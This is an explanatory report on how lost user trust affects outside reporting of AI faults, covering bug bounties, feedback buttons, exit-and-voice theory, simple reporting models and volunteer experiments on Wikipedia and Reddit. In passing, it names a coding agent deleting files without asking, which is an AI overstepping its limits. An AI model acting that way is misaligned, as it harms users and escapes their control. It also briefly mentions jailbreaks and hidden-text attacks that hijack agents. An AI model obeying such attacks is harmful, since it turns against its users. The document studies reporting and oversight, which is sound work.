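# How loss of user trust affects safety reporting to AI developers

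## Safety feedback channels and the claim about trust

AI developers test their systems before release, but they keep finding problems afterwards that the tests missed. They learn about many of these problems from outsiders, including people who use a chatbot all day, security researchers, volunteer testers and companies that build products on a model. A safety feedback channel is any way for these people to tell a developer about harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour of its systems. Nearly all of this reporting is voluntary. This section therefore examines the claim that when a developer loses its users' trust, it no longer learns about some of its own faults.

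### One report, from discovery to fix

Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it returned what looked like a stranger's medical information. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting this through Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. A reviewer closed the report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. He filed a second report, which reviewers marked as a duplicate, and then a third. OpenAI eventually reopened the case because a broader internal review had found a real technical fault that occurred "only in narrow conditions". The company fixed the fault, rated it P1, the critical grade, and paid him $2,000.

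OpenAI did not confirm that the text belonged to another user or that it contained health data. A language model can generate a convincing fake patient file, and neither Uzonyi, as an outsider, nor a reviewer who only tried to repeat the prompt could tell whether this text was fabricated or leaked. Uzonyi argues that someone with access to the company's internal records needs to check such reports before anyone closes them, and that nobody seems to have done so at first.

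Triage is the sorting of incoming reports by credibility and urgency, and in this case it failed at first but later succeeded. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a system's safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is a real event that led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A vulnerability is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident; security professionals use the word, while safety engineers tend to say "hazard". OpenAI's fault was clearly a flaw, and it was also an incident if the medical details were real. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, is also a flaw, though many programmes will not accept reports of one.

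Under coordinated disclosure, a person reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the developer has had time to fix it. Uzonyi asked OpenAI for a publication date once the fix was in, and OpenAI replied that its analysis was still under way. For a while he could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith under stated rules. *Safe harbor*, guidance from HackerOne, another bounty platform, recommends a clear statement that such research is authorised, because the law is vague. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) added a version for AI testing. Protection from bans matters as much as protection from lawsuits, because a researcher without an account usually cannot study a closed model.

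### What each channel carries

The easiest channel to use is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, but few people press it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Their prompts showed pleasure or, more often, annoyance in about 8% of turns, so most of these reactions went unrated. The ratings users do give are mostly about quality. On the public chatbot described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of the bot's messages, mostly for nonsense or off-topic answers. They picked "inappropriate" as the reason for only 0.1% of messages.

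Written feedback inside the product gives developers more information than a rating. Users may enter it in a text box that opens after they rate a response or, in some coding tools, type a command that sends a comment with a record of the session. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Three quarters had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and 29% had written feedback. Those who wrote mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the system or report a bug. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed motives. Only 11.2% of those who wrote had heard back from OpenAI.

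Content-report forms serve the narrower purpose of telling a company that its service displayed something illegal or against its rules. OpenAI offers a web form for this and also lets users flag content inside ChatGPT. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders from ChatGPT, and reported the worst 20 one by one. Two weeks later they had one reply, which did not indicate which report it answered. This was a small test from a single account. A missing reply does not prove that nobody read the report, but the sender cannot tell whether anyone did.

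Bug bounties get the most usable reports, because they pay for proof. When OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March, alongside its older security programme, it asked for reports of problems such as attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, and required that the attack work at least half the time. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a similar move, a separate bounty for AI with clearer rules on scope and reward. Getting reports of this quality means excluding some kinds of problem, and OpenAI's public programme leaves out jailbreaks.

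For jailbreaks, OpenAI prefers invited red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail so that the failures can be fixed. It offers up to $50,000, in a private programme, for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026). The company chooses both the testers and the question, and it learns a great deal about that question.

Everyone else can report faults publicly, on social media or on an issue tracker, which is an open list of bug reports where other users can confirm a fault or add detail. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained publicly in 2026 about faults that the company later acknowledged. Longpre and colleagues say people post jailbreaks on social media partly because even experienced researchers struggle to find reporting channels. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre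 describes the choice as an email to the developer that nobody sees again or a public shaming, neither of which guarantees a fix.

Incident databases come last in the sequence. A typical entry, the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), is a machine-written summary of press coverage with a label marking it as an incident or a hazard. It concerns a vulnerability at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that exposed passwords and hidden model reasoning. Entries like this help people compare cases across companies, but they give late warning because they appear after a journalist has reported the story.

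### Why a few users supply so much

A power user is someone who uses a system heavily enough to notice changes and faults that most users miss. Suppose a fault appears at random in one session out of 5,000. Someone with 10 sessions a month has a 0.2% chance of seeing it that month, and someone with 1,000 sessions has an 18% chance. But one odd answer is easy to dismiss, and people tend to report a fault when they have seen it twice. The chance of that in a month is about 1 in 550,000 for the light user and 1 in 57 for the heavy user, so 100 times the use gives nearly 10,000 times the chance of noticing a pattern. Power users also repeat the same kinds of task, which gives them something to compare against, and many can write down the steps that produced the fault.

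Frequent and experienced users seem more willing to give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely to press the rating buttons, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample of early adopters does not represent ChatGPT's users today.

Having a model look for faults would probably not fully replace reports from these users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a related test. The researchers planted errors in 2,000 model answers and asked two other models to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, while the smaller one went from 42.7% to 77.9%. For the errors that the larger model fixed only with feedback,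 a strong model was asked to choose between the two revisions, and it preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. This suggests that a model that misses a fault is also poor at recognising the repair. Feedback also helped when it came from complaints in real conversations, although the automatic scoring there agreed only weakly with human checkers. The study covered ordinary mistakes in answers, so extending its findings to safety faults is an inference, though a reasonable one.

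### The claim as a causal chain

Trust here means reporters' expectation that a report will be read, acted on and not punished. The claim is that when an event lowers this trust, reporters change their behaviour, so the developer learns of faults later or learns less about them, and the harm lasts longer.

Any step in the claim can fail. For example, reporters who distrust a company may write more, and more loudly. Uzonyi filed a third report even though the first two received discouraging answers. His persistence is weak evidence against the claim, though, because we wouldn't know about his case if he had given up, and people who give up after one closed ticket don't write case studies.

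Slower user reports also do not always prolong harm by the same amount, because a developer learns of a fault from whichever source finds it first, whether users, its own monitoring or its own tests. For example, users might have reported a fault on day 3, while the company's monitoring would have caught it on day 10. If distrust delays the users' reports until day 20, the company still learns of the fault on day 10, so a 17-day delay in reporting delays discovery by seven days. If monitoring would have caught the fault first anyway, slower reports do not delay discovery at all. Trust matters most for faults that only users can see. Some faults last because the company knows about them but has other priorities, and better reporting alone will not help with those.

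Anger about price or quality falls outside the chain, at least at first. A subscriber who resents a price rise, or thinks the new model writes worse than the old one, may still expect the company to read a bug report, and now has a reason to send one. Nam and colleagues found that developers with more negative prompts were slightly less likely to return to the tool, a correlation of 0.15. This is limited evidence about satisfaction and leaving, and it doesn't measure what those developers expected to happen to a report. A useful test is whether an event gives people reason to change what they expect to happen to their next report. A ban for good-faith testing, unlike a price rise, gives them a strong reason. Some cases are harder to classify. When a company denies a drop in quality that its users can see for themselves, a complaint about the product turns into a complaint about being ignored.

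### Five ways a channel can get worse

"Reporters change their behaviour" covers several different things, and each would leave its own mark in a developer's records.

| What gets worse | Data that would show it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reports | Valid reports per active user, by month, before and after the event | A better product; a form that is harder to find; users leaving over price |
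| Poorer reports | Share of reports with model version, access route and steps to reproduce | An influx of beginners or of AI-written reports |
| Less candour | Share of anonymous reports; gaps between what researchers tell the developer and what they later publish | Legal advice; employers' rules |
| A different venue | Share of confirmed faults that appeared in public before the developer had a report | Scope rules that exclude the fault; a wish for public credit |
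| A less representative set of reporters | Reporters' languages, regions and kinds of use, compared with those of all users | A change in who uses the product |

The difficulty is in the table's right-hand column. People may stop reporting because it is inconvenient, which can look like distrust. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one shared flaw to a dozen developers could take a day or more of filling in forms. A rise in the number of reports can also hide a loss of trust. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that AI tools have caused a surge of vulnerability reports, and that the Internet Bug Bounty, a well-known programme, paused new submissions because of it. In a year like this, a developer could lose half its best reporters and still receive more reports. The first row of the table therefore uses valid reports per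 active user, but even that figure would barely change if the people who stopped were a few hundred power users.

### What developers publish

No major AI developer appears to publish a running count of the fault reports it receives from users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports. The closest substitute comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to report how many notices of illegal or rule-breaking content they receive. OpenAI publishes its counts in a spreadsheet with its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. They cover only the EU, and OpenAI cautions that they may not be comparable from one period to the next. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) starts in May 2025 and leaves out the parts of Claude.ai that fall outside the law. Neither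 company's report has an obvious place for complaints about how a model behaves, such as a coding agent deleting files without asking.

The European figures should improve. The European Commission was still considering stricter duties for ChatGPT when *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered the test with the 13-year-old's account. It imposed them on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Services under these duties report twice a year, with data for each calendar month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Researchers could then compare the months before and after a controversy, but still only for notices about content.

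Anthropic publishes one series of figures that bears on trust, its counts of account bans and appeals. *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 bans overturned. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and its January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million for the second half. The July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned for the first half of 2026. Overturned bans therefore rose from about 4% of appeals in the second half of 2024 to about 11% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not say how many of the banned users were testing its models in good faith, which is the figure most relevant to safety reporting.

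Only the companies can compare the number of reports they received before and after an event. Until one of them does, evidence on whether lost trust reduces reporting has to come from fields that have counted reports for decades, experiments on other online communities, and single episodes that people have reconstructed from postmortems and public posts. These episodes over-represent faults that somebody eventually reported. None of these sources will include a fault that a disillusioned user noticed and kept quiet about.

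## Theories of why people report, stay silent or leave

A user who notices a fault in an AI system can report it, say nothing or stop using the system. The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in a 1970 book about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Managers notice exit because it costs them money, but they have to guess why people left, whereas a complaint includes an explanation.

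### Why the best complainers leave first

Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality, and who would make the most useful complaints, are often the first to leave. When a public school declines, for example, the parents who follow its teaching most closely may move their children to private schools, and officials then hear less criticism. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, a review of how political scientists have used Hirschman's ideas, Schoppa notes that officials might even welcome this.

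An AI developer's power users are like those parents in that they notice a decline early and usually know what rival products can do. If they cancel, the company loses a small share of its subscriptions but a large share of its good bug reports, and its accounts show only the lost subscriptions.

In Hirschman's theory, loyalty delays leaving. A loyal member who could leave stays and complains, which gives the organisation time to recover. Loyalty is not the same as trust in the sense used here, because someone can be fond of a chatbot and still expect that nobody at the company will read a bug report.

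The theory predicts that when a product gets worse, the number of valid reports falls faster than the number of users. It would be wrong about AI developers if their best reporters left no sooner than other users, or kept sending reports after they left.

Hirschman later decided that he had been too timid about voice. In a follow-up essay also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) argues that people complain more readily when the public interest is at stake, because some of them find the effort rewarding in itself. He gives the example of car buyers, who respond to an ugly design by choosing another make but complain about a safety problem. If this holds for AI, an unpopular change in a chatbot's style should reduce safety reports to its developer less than one might fear. The survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu is some evidence against this, since ChatGPT users put social and ethical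 concerns last among their reasons for writing feedback.

The same essay explains that voice matters so much in a new industry because suppliers often do not know how to provide the service well and need detailed information about their own performance. Exit gives them little of this information, and sometimes none. Hirschman describes dissatisfied customers who switch between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. If users moved this way between three chatbots with the same fault, each company's subscriber count would hardly change.

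### Silence and the cost of leaving

Hirschman's early critics pointed out that he had treated two separate decisions as one. According to Schoppa, the political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1974 that people decide whether to leave separately from whether to speak. A user can therefore cancel a subscription and send one last bug report, or keep paying and say nothing. Silent users who stay are the hardest for a developer to detect, because their activity looks the same as that of satisfied customers.

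People often stay because leaving is hard. Hirschman admitted in the follow-up essay that he had too readily assumed leaving was easy, and gave the example of a firm that has spent time and money training a specialised supplier. A company that has built its product on one developer's model is in a similar position. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, extends the point to individuals, arguing that an available model is not a real alternative for people who cannot transfer their established ways of working to it.

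Theorists disagree about whether people complain more or less when they cannot easily leave. A formal model by the political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder implies that complaints have power only when the person complaining could leave. Schoppa objects that the model assumes that the government already knows how its policies affect people and that one side's gain is the other's loss. Without those assumptions, a complaint can change a policy simply by informing the policymakers. Fault reports fit Schoppa's case well, because a developer often does not know about the fault and usually wants to know.

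Schoppa expects governments to respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. In between, leaving is hard enough that most people stay, but they are not desperate enough to organise. This prediction is based on reasoning, not measurements. Still, many power users of AI systems may be in this middle range, because they have months of saved work in one product but can easily open a rival one.

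Some evidence on the question comes from two other industries. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) matched daily records of late flights to several million tweets that mentioned or addressed seven large US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. People tweeted more at an airline when its flights ran late, and the increase was larger at airports the airline dominated. Complaints about American telephone companies follow a similar pattern. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo found considerable support for Hirschman's ideas in data on local telephone service, and Gans and colleagues report that customers in more competitive markets complained less.

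Gans and colleagues explain the airline result with a model in which complaining depends on an unwritten promise. After a bad experience, a customer can complain with a little effort, and the firm can then offer some compensation. If the two will never deal with each other again, the firm has no reason to compensate the customer, so the customer has no reason to complain. Repeated dealings make the promise believable, because the firm expects to lose the customer if it breaks it. A dominant airline earns more from each customer, so it has more to lose. This is close to the claim about trust, because customers in the model do not complain if they do not expect the firm to make amends.

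The airline data only partly fit this. People who got a reply from an airline were more likely to tweet at it again, but airlines tended to answer their most valuable customers, who may have been more likely to write again anyway. The airlines also already knew which flights were late, so the tweets are good evidence about when people complain but weaker evidence about when they report something new.

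*Extending the Hirschman Model* proposes adding retaliation, grudge-holding and avoidance to Hirschman's list of responses. Retaliation matters for AI safety because it can look like voice in the data. A user who posts a working jailbreak to embarrass a company informs the company, but also informs people who want to misuse the model.

### One reporter's decision

A simple model can show how trust enters the decision to report. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any study. The value to one user of sending a private report is:

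p(V + R) − c − qL

Here p is the chance that the developer acts on the report, V is what a fix is worth to the user, and R is the reward, which the developer gives only if it acts. The effort of reporting is c. The chance that the developer punishes the user, for instance with a ban, is q, and L is how much the punishment would harm the user. Trust, as defined earlier, means a high p and a low q.

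Suppose V is 30, R is 10, c is 8 and L is 100. A user who trusts the developer estimates p at 0.5 and q at 0.02, so a private report is worth 0.5 × (30 + 10) − 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 10. Posting about the fault publicly is worth 4 in attention and satisfaction, and staying silent is worth 0, so reporting privately is the user's best option.

Then something happens that lowers p to 0.2 and raises q to 0.05. The private report is now worth 8 − 8 − 5 = −5, so the user posts publicly. If 100 users did the same, the developer would have received 100 private reports before the event and none after it, but the total number of reports would still be 100. Lost trust can move reports from private to public channels without reducing their number. The developer may still learn about every fault, but it no longer has time to fix the faults before attackers know about them.

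Users with no audience would gain little from posting publicly. If they gained nothing, losing trust in the developer would make them silent. The same event can therefore lead well-known researchers to post more while everyone else says less, and an observer who follows social media would see only the researchers' posts.

The model also gives a rough idea of which remedies would bring this user back, if the public post is still worth 4.

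| After the loss of trust, the developer... | Value of a private report | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | −5 | posts publicly |
| removes all risk of punishment | 0 | posts publicly |
| makes reporting effortless | 3 | posts publicly |
| does both of these | 8 | reports privately |
| raises the reward from 10 to 60 | 5 | reports privately |
| convinces the user that p is 0.5 again | 7 | reports privately |

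Paying users to report is an expensive remedy here because they think they are unlikely to receive a reward, and so value it at only a fifth of its amount. Different numbers would change the results, but a reward will always be worth less to people who doubt that the developer will act.

Among other things, the model leaves out the risk that a company will ban someone for a public post, which would lower the value of posting. It also leaves out anger, which can make a public complaint more satisfying and may be one reason some users have reported more while angry. Leaving also changes the calculation, because someone who has left gains little from a fix. If V falls to 5, a private report would be worth −2.5 even to a user with the original level of trust.

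The model's central prediction is that when people expect less from a report, a larger share of confirmed faults will appear in public before the developer receives a private report. A developer could test this by asking its regular reporters, before and after a controversy, how likely they think the developer is to act on a report or punish them for it. If their answers got much worse but they kept reporting privately at the same rate, the model would be wrong about why they report.

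### Who stops reporting

The total also depends on which users lose trust. Suppose a product has 1,000 users and one flaw. Each of 100 power users has a 0.10 chance of noticing the flaw, and each of the other 900 users has a 0.005 chance. On average, 10 power users and 4.5 others would notice it.

At first, power users report 30% of what they notice and the others report 5%. The developer can expect 3 reports from power users and 0.225 from everyone else, or 3.225 in all. A controversy then lowers the power users' reporting rate to 5%, while the other 90% of users, who may not have heard about it, report at the same rate as before. Expected reports fall to 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, a drop of 78%.

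A developer needs only one good report to learn of the flaw. If people notice and report independently of each other, the chance that the developer gets at least one good report falls from 96% to 52%. To make up for the lost reports, the 900 others would have to report about 61% of what they noticed, twelve times their usual rate.

The example assumes that power users notice the flaw more often than other users do. If both groups noticed it equally often, power users would supply a much smaller share of the reports and their silence would matter less. A developer could check this by calculating what share of its confirmed faults its heaviest users reported first. If that share were close to their share of all users, the developer would have little reason to worry about them in particular.

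### Real reports in a larger pile

Reviewers may also miss real faults when they receive more reports than they can read. Suppose a developer's staff can read 1,000 reports a month. If they receive 1,000, of which 50 describe real faults, they see all 50. If the total rises to 5,000 but still includes only 50 real faults, the share of real reports falls from 5% to 1%, and staff who read 1,000 at random would see about 10 of them.

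Filtering the reports first helps, but not enough. A filter might keep 90% of real reports and throw out 90% of the rest. From the pile of 1,000, it would pass on 45 real reports and 95 others, so about a third of what staff read would be real. From the pile of 5,000, it would pass on the same 45 with 495 others, so only one in 12 would be real. Staff who mostly see worthless reports may start closing tickets faster, including some like Uzonyi's.

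This can reduce trust even when the developer has done nothing to offend anyone. If staff read only one report in five, the chance that the developer acts on a careful reporter's report falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and in the model above the value of a private report falls from 10 to −6. The reporter sees only that nobody answered and can't tell whether the company is overwhelmed or indifferent.

Too many low-quality reports could cause a drop in useful ones that people might otherwise blame on a scandal. If this is the cause, the developer's response times should get worse before good reporters leave, and better sorting should bring those reporters back. If good reporters leave while the developer is still answering quickly, low-quality reports are probably not the reason.

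### Reporting as a public good

A fix helps everyone who uses the product, including people who didn't report the problem. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect people to contribute too little to it, because each can hope that someone else will. Hirschman says that people who seem apathetic often care considerably about the outcome but expect someone else to make the effort.

The reporter model left this out, because it counted the whole value of the fix as a benefit of the user's own report. Suppose ten power users have noticed the flaw and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. For any one of them, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other nine will report it. At p = 0.5, the expected benefit from the fix was 15, but only about 0.6 of that depends on this user's own report. Even with the chance of a reward, reporting now has a negative expected value for a purely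 self-interested user. If everyone reasons this way, a flaw that ten people have seen may go unreported.

People do report faults, so many of them must have other motives. Hirschman argues that working for a public aim can feel like a benefit rather than a burden. In the model, this would make c very small or even negative for some people. Hirschman also thinks the taste for public action fluctuates much more than ordinary consumer tastes do, which would make the supply of reports unstable.

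Free riding should also weaken when other people stop contributing. If the ten power users' reporting rate fell to 5%, the chance that none of the other nine would report would rise from 4% to 63%, so each person's report would matter much more. But users have to know that the others have stopped reporting. They can see on a public issue tracker that nobody has mentioned the fault yet, but they can't see this in a private channel.

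If free riding is important, people should be less likely to report a fault when they think many others have seen it. A developer that received hundreds of separate reports of every obvious fault would have good reason to doubt that free riding is important, at least for faults that are easy to report.

### Payment and voluntary effort

Paying people is one possible answer to the free-rider problem, but it can backfire. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued in 1970 that paying for blood could reduce donations, because donors would no longer feel they were making a gift. Economists call this effect motivation crowding. In later experiments, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that people paid a very small amount for a task put in less effort than people paid nothing, while larger payments increased effort.

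The reporter model can reproduce this pattern. For the user who trusts the developer, a report with no reward is worth 0.5 × 30 − 8 − 2 = 5. If 10 of the 30 is the satisfaction of having helped, and any payment removes that satisfaction, a token reward of 4 lowers the report's value from 5 to 2, while a generous reward of 20 raises it to 10.

Crowding out is probably less of a concern for professional security researchers, who need an income and may never have thought of their reports as gifts, than for ordinary users who report faults out of goodwill. But payment can also be a sign of respect, and some volunteer testers have complained about companies using their work without paying for it. Not paying them may do more harm than paying them would.

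The clearest test would be to study a developer that starts paying for one kind of report but not for others. Crowding theory predicts that unpaid reports will fall, and that if the developer later stops paying, reports of the paid kind will drop below their original level. If unpaid reports held steady or rose, crowding would not be a strong objection to paying. Researchers would have to check that people had not relabelled their reports to qualify for a reward.

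### Withholding data as leverage

People may stay silent because reporting is not worth the trouble, but they can also use silence to bargain. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power that people have over technology companies because important technologies depend on the public's data. People can use this power by holding a data strike, in which they stop supplying data or delete what they have already supplied, or by helping a competitor improve its products.

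Vincent and colleagues think such strikes can work without central leadership, but that organisers can achieve more by recruiting power users, who have a disproportionate influence on systems that learn from data. Many people seem open to taking part. In a survey they cite, half the respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's technology as a protest, and 30% were already doing so. But research on people who try to give up a technology shows that they find it hard when the product is useful to them.

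The authors also describe a limit that affects ordinary training data more than fault reports. Many studies have found that each additional batch of data improves a model less than the one before, so a company might barely notice losing the conversations of 100 users among millions. Nothing similar can replace the first report of an unknown fault. In the example with 1,000 users, the developer's chance of learning about the flaw fell by almost half when 100 people stopped reporting most of what they saw.

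Withholding fault reports is nevertheless an awkward way to bargain. Unlike a fall in usage, unsent reports are invisible to the company, so strikers would have to announce that they were withholding them. The strike would also leave other users exposed to the unreported faults, which could discourage people who report because they care about safety from joining.

In a developer's records, a strike should look different from a loss of trust. Strikers would stop reporting at about the same time, make a demand and start again once the company met it. If reports declined gradually, without an announcement, and stayed low after the company had given users what they asked for, data leverage would be a poor explanation. More likely, people would have stopped expecting anyone to act on their reports.

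## Experiments and protests in online communities

Wikipedia and Reddit depend on unpaid volunteers, much as AI developers depend on outsiders who report faults. Wikipedia's editors write and correct its articles, and Reddit's moderators keep spam and abuse out of its forums (subreddits). Both sites record nearly everything their volunteers do, so researchers can track what volunteers do after someone thanks them, rejects their work or angers them. Some researchers have also run randomised experiments, which can show what causes people to contribute more. These tested awards, thanks and clearer rules, and none set out to damage trust. Better evidence on the effects of lost trust comes from two protests in 2023, one on Reddit and one on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

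### Awards and thanks

Wikipedia editors can give each other barnstars, small picture awards that they post on the recipient's public page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, tested whether these awards make people work more. They ranked 144,120 active editors of the English Wikipedia by total edits, kept the top 1%, and dropped anyone who already had a barnstar or held administrative powers. They drew 200 of the remaining editors at random, gave barnstars to 100, and followed all 200 for 90 days.

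Editors who received barnstars and those who did not both slowed down, as people chosen for being unusually active tend to do, but the recipients slowed down less. Restivo and van de Rijt report that the award raised median productivity by 60%. Five of the 100 recipients made no further edits, compared with 14 of the 100 editors who received no barnstar.

The size of the main effect depends on whether the reported totals include the month before the award. After 90 days, the median recipient had a total of 2.94 times the edits made in that month, and the median non-recipient 2.21 times. The paper describes these totals as edits made after the award, in which case the recipient's figure is 33% higher, still a large gain for a free picture. If the totals include the earlier month, subtracting it leaves 1.94 and 1.21, and the gap rises to 60%.

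Twelve recipients later received more barnstars from other editors, compared with two people in the other group. Those twelve had not been editing more than other recipients, so the first award probably raised their standing. The people in this sample were very heavy contributors whom nobody had recognised before, much like those an AI developer would most want to keep. However, recipients had reason to think that a fellow editor had noticed their work, and other editors could see the award, neither of which is true of an automatic email from a company.

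Awards also seem to encourage newcomers to stay. In *Fostering Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, Gallus randomly gave symbolic awards to new Wikipedia editors and found a sizeable effect on retention that lasted for the following four quarters.

A larger trial tested private thanks, which are more like a developer's reply to a report. Wikipedia has a button that lets one editor thank another for a particular edit. Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn't just for Turkey Day* (2020) describes how the researcher J. Nathan Matias and four colleagues selected 15,558 newcomers and experienced editors on the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias and encouraged volunteers to thank half of them. *Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2020) reports that everyone in the trial had recently made an edit that an automatic classifier rated as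 harmless and well-meant. The 334 volunteers looked at edits from the half chosen for thanks and decided whether to send any.

The thanks raised two-week retention by 2 percentage points, for example from 11% to 13% on the Arabic Wikipedia. Volunteers therefore had to consider about 50 editors to keep one who would otherwise have left. People in the thanked group also sent 43% more thanks to others, but the researchers detected no effect on the time they gave to Wikipedia over six weeks. Any effect was very probably under three minutes a week.

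An earlier study without randomisation found that thanks strongly increased editors' activity in the short term. The results probably differ because people tend to thank editors who are already busy. The airline findings in the previous section have the same problem, since the airlines may have replied to customers who would have tweeted again anyway. A developer that finds its thanked reporters more active than its unthanked ones learns very little about the effect of thanks unless it chose whom to thank at random.

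Matias and his colleagues also tested whether sending thanks benefits the sender, and found no clear effect on how people felt about their work. In the same survey, editors who spent more time watching for vandalism, which is similar to the work of staff who triage fault reports, said they felt more drained than others but also more positive about their contributions.

Volunteers can object to appreciation if they think someone is using it to influence them. *Random Rewards Rejected* (Kudpung, 2019), written by a Wikipedia editor, describes how two Carnegie Mellon University researchers planned to give editors awards called barnstars at random. The university's ethics board had approved the study, but the researchers withdrew it after editors complained that it was a social experiment. The editors were objecting to the research, and might have welcomed the awards from each other. Still, a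 developer that thanks every reporter in the same words may gain less than trials of appreciation suggest, because identical thanks don't show that anyone read the report.

### Posting the rules

A developer can also tell people what it wants before they write. In 2016, r/science, a subreddit with 13.5 million subscribers, had about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who were removing roughly half of all comments by newcomers. The moderators wanted to know whether displaying the rules would help or frighten people away. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes the trial they ran with Matias, who published it in a scientific journal in 2019.

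For 29 days, software placed a notice at the top of some of 2,190 discussions of new research. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reproduces the notice, which stated that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and off-topic comments, how many moderators there were, and that they encouraged respectful discussion. The moderators adjusted their own software so that they would not know which discussions had the notice.

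The notice increased newcomers' comments by 70% on average. It also made their comments about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, up from 52.5%.

The newcomers did create more work for moderators. If newcomers would have written 1,000 comments without the notice, they would write 1,700 with it. Comments that follow the rules would nearly double, from 525 to about 1,035, but those that break the rules would rise from 475 to about 665, giving moderators 40% more to remove. In an earlier report to the community, Matias (2016) gave a similar figure for all comments, with removals rising by 36.1% in ordinary discussions. In live question sessions with invited guests, however, the notice reduced removals by 28.6%.

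Matias could not tell whether the notice changed how people behaved or who chose to comment. One review, *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, suggests that newcomers write more because a notice makes them confident that their comments will follow the rules and not attract abuse. A person wondering whether to report a jailbreak has a similar doubt, since it is often unclear whether the developer accepts such reports or bans people for them. The trial covered one well-run community, but it gives a developer reason to expect that a short statement on the reporting form of what it accepts would bring in more good reports, though the developer would need more staff to read the bad ones.

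### Explaining a rejection

Most replies that reporters get from developers are rejections, because the report is a duplicate, out of scope or not reproducible. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied a similar kind of rejection in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). Using 32 million Reddit posts, they compared what people did after moderators removed a post with and without an explanation. People who had received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which matters to a company with thousands of reports to answer.

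This was an observational study. Moderators choose which users receive explanations, and they may put more effort into users who seem likely to learn. The researchers' statistical models could adjust only for differences recorded in Reddit's data.

In a separate survey the same year, Jhaver and other colleagues questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed some frustration. People who had received an explanation, or had read the community's rules beforehand, were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. Psychologists who study courts and the police, notably Tom Tyler, have long argued that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they think the procedure behind it was fair. The survey fits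 that argument, although it did not track whether people actually posted again.

Rejection without help may also make people's work worse. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) describes two earlier studies of negative feedback. In one, commenters whose posts were downvoted wrote worse comments afterwards, and those comments received even lower scores than their quality deserved. In the other, the more downvotes a person's question received on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, the lower their next question scored.

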